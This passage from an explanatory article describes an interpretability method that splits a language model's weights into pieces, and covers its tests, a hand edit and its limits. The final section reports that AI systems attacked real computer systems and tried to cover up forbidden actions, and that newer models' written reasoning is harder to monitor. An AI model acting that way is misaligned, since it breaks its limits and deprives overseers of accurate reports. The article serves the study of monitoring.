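Some of this fragility may be unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 unneeded pieces each add a random 0.01 or −0.01 to some signal. Their sum is usually about 1 or −1, which the model can tolerate. A search that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to call all these pieces important, since nobody would choose that combination in practice.

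To limit this, they made the search use the same removals for all 128 texts in a batch, so it couldn't adapt to the noise in a single text. The search still caused the collapse. They suspect that a better decomposition could be much more robust, but they aren't sure how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking whether the decomposition holds up under the removals that someone might actually make.

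### Why the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%. To explain this prediction, the team searched again for the pieces that mattered, this time counting only their effect on the word "her". They then measured the direct effect of each remaining piece on each later one:

attribution = (slope of the later piece's activation along the earlier one's) × (earlier piece's activation) × (earlier piece's importance).

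A piece's activation here is v · h. The slope is computed with the paths through other pieces blocked, so it excludes indirect effects. This is again gradient times input, applied to pieces instead of pixels. It again underrates effects that have leveled off, for instance where an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token.

The result was a graph of 150 pieces with two main pathways. The first begins at "princess", where a piece in the first feed-forward block leads to another that is active on women's names and text about women. The last layer's attention moves this information from "princess" to "lost", where another piece raises the probability of "her". Removing that piece from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The second pathway begins at "lost", detects a verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

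One component in the first pathway was also active in unrelated contexts, especially scientific ones, so even this carefully chosen example includes a component without a single clear function.

When the team dropped the random and adversarial removals, the search returned a graph of only six pieces, nearly all from these two pathways. Those six pieces predicted "her" with a probability of 89.5%, higher than in the full model, and they also worked for "The lady lost". But they are not the whole mechanism, because the probability fell below 0.05% when an adversarial search could switch other pieces partly back on. The six pieces raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favor other words. Under the same kind of search, the 150-piece graph gave "her" a probability of 44.3%, so it is also incomplete, though much less so.

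For "The prince lost", the search without adversarial removals again found six pieces. Most of them were not specific to men, and when the team ran the princess sentence using only these six, the model predicted "his". The model may predict "his" by default and switch to "her" only when there is specific evidence for it.

A second case, in which the model has to close an angle bracket, shows that the weaker test can be very misleading. In the full model, removing one layer's attention output pieces at the last token lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 54.7% to 1.5%. With every piece outside the graph switched off, removing the same pieces left the probability at almost 100%. Many earlier methods for finding circuits rely on this weaker kind of test. The circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found passed a stricter pair of tests, but they weren't tested with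 an adversarial search either.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece's label is right, changing the piece should change the behavior the label describes and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six pieces in one matrix that were active on the first character of an emoticon but mostly inactive elsewhere, even on the same character in other contexts. They rewrote one of the six so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

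They left the piece's v alone, so it still responded to the start of an emoticon, and replaced its u with a vector that raises the probability of "o". If û is the direction for "o", scaled to length one, the new matrix is

W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ,

where α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign in front of αû is there because v · h is negative when this piece is active, and the two minus signs cancel.

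The edit worked. It used the model's own way of recognizing emoticons, whereas a rule that replaced the token after every colon would have ruined ordinary text. The team compared the edit's side effects with those of LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less.

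The comparison slightly favors LoRA, because the team used the piece to find the training examples. But the team acknowledges that they chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them. Editing the piece for femaleness that was also active in scientific text would have been a harder test. The experiment is good evidence about one piece, and an edit like this could be useful when labeled examples are scarce.

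### Whether other runs would find the same pieces

A real weight matrix, like the 2×2 example, can be split in more than one valid way. VPD's penalties favor some splits, but its optimizer starts from random values and could produce different pieces in different runs. If it did, the pieces would partly reflect the method rather than the model.

The team ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available pieces. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, by a somewhat stricter count than the one that gave 9,972. Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all the units they were given, and larger transcoders split broad features into narrower ones. The number of pieces VPD finds therefore seems to depend on the model, not on how many are available. But two runs can use the same number of pieces without using the same ones. Ruling this out would require showing that each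 piece in one run has a close match in another, with the same effect on the same tokens.

The grouping of pieces into full components is even less certain. A component is supposed to capture a whole mechanism across several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues join pieces that tend to be important on the same tokens, but they did not tune the setting that controls how many groups result. The method also can't join pieces that act on different tokens, such as those that carry femaleness from "princess" to "lost". They mostly interpreted the pieces one by one.

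### Testing the labels

VPD has an advantage over labeling pieces by their strongest activations, because importance in VPD depends on the effect of removing a piece. The examples for a piece are the tokens where the model seems to need it, not just those where v · h is large.

To test whether a component's examples have something in common, the team showed a language model several texts in which the component was important and one in which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The components did about as well as transcoder features once the team ignored importances below 0.1. The test doesn't check whether a component's label describes it correctly.

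The automatic labels contained some errors. They omitted that two query pieces are active mainly right after the first token of a text, and that a piece in the "her" graph is important when a pronoun is about to follow. The researchers found these errors by reading the examples themselves, which they could do for only a small share of the 9,972 pieces.

Interventions tested some labels more directly, by checking predictions that follow from them. Removing the piece for femaleness made the model produce "his", removing the query piece for recent tokens reduced attention to them, and the emoticon edit changed emoticons. A label based only on examples deserves less confidence until it passes a similar test, or a simulation test like the one Tigges and colleagues used for neurons.

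### From 67 million parameters to larger models

In a May 2026 post, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team said that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". That seems optimistic, because Llama-7B, the model with the super weight, is about 100 times larger than the one they decomposed, and current leading models are larger still.

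The network that estimates importance is one obstacle to decomposing larger models. Based on the dimensions in the paper, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It must produce an output for every piece, so it will have to grow with the number of pieces, though perhaps not in proportion to the model. The adversarial search is another obstacle, because deeper models may need more search steps at every training step and the researchers usually have to tune the search's learning rate. They list improving both among the changes that would help with larger models. They also suggest decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts, which could take much less compute but would miss the pieces that matter in other texts.

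Even a successful decomposition of a large model might be too long to read. The "her" graph had 150 pieces for one word in a three-word prompt, and the team described only a few of them and hopes to automate the rest. They also note that a graph of attributions doesn't show how the pieces combine in the model's nonlinear steps, so nobody could calculate the prediction from the graph alone.

### Why two large laboratories changed their priorities

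Meanwhile, some of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from complete decompositions. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's team made a similar statement a year later.

The main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team had long been to understand models fully by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. The team's priorities shifted substantially over the past year, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), and it now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at other levels of detail.

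One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to monitor the models' internal signals directly.

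Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it to the public. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation led to the decision.

These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that a complete decomposition is impossible, but they favor methods that can answer a narrow question about a very large model now. For example, to learn whether a model believed it was attacking a real company, an investigator needs a reliable reading of that belief at one moment and can leave most of the model's weights unexplained.
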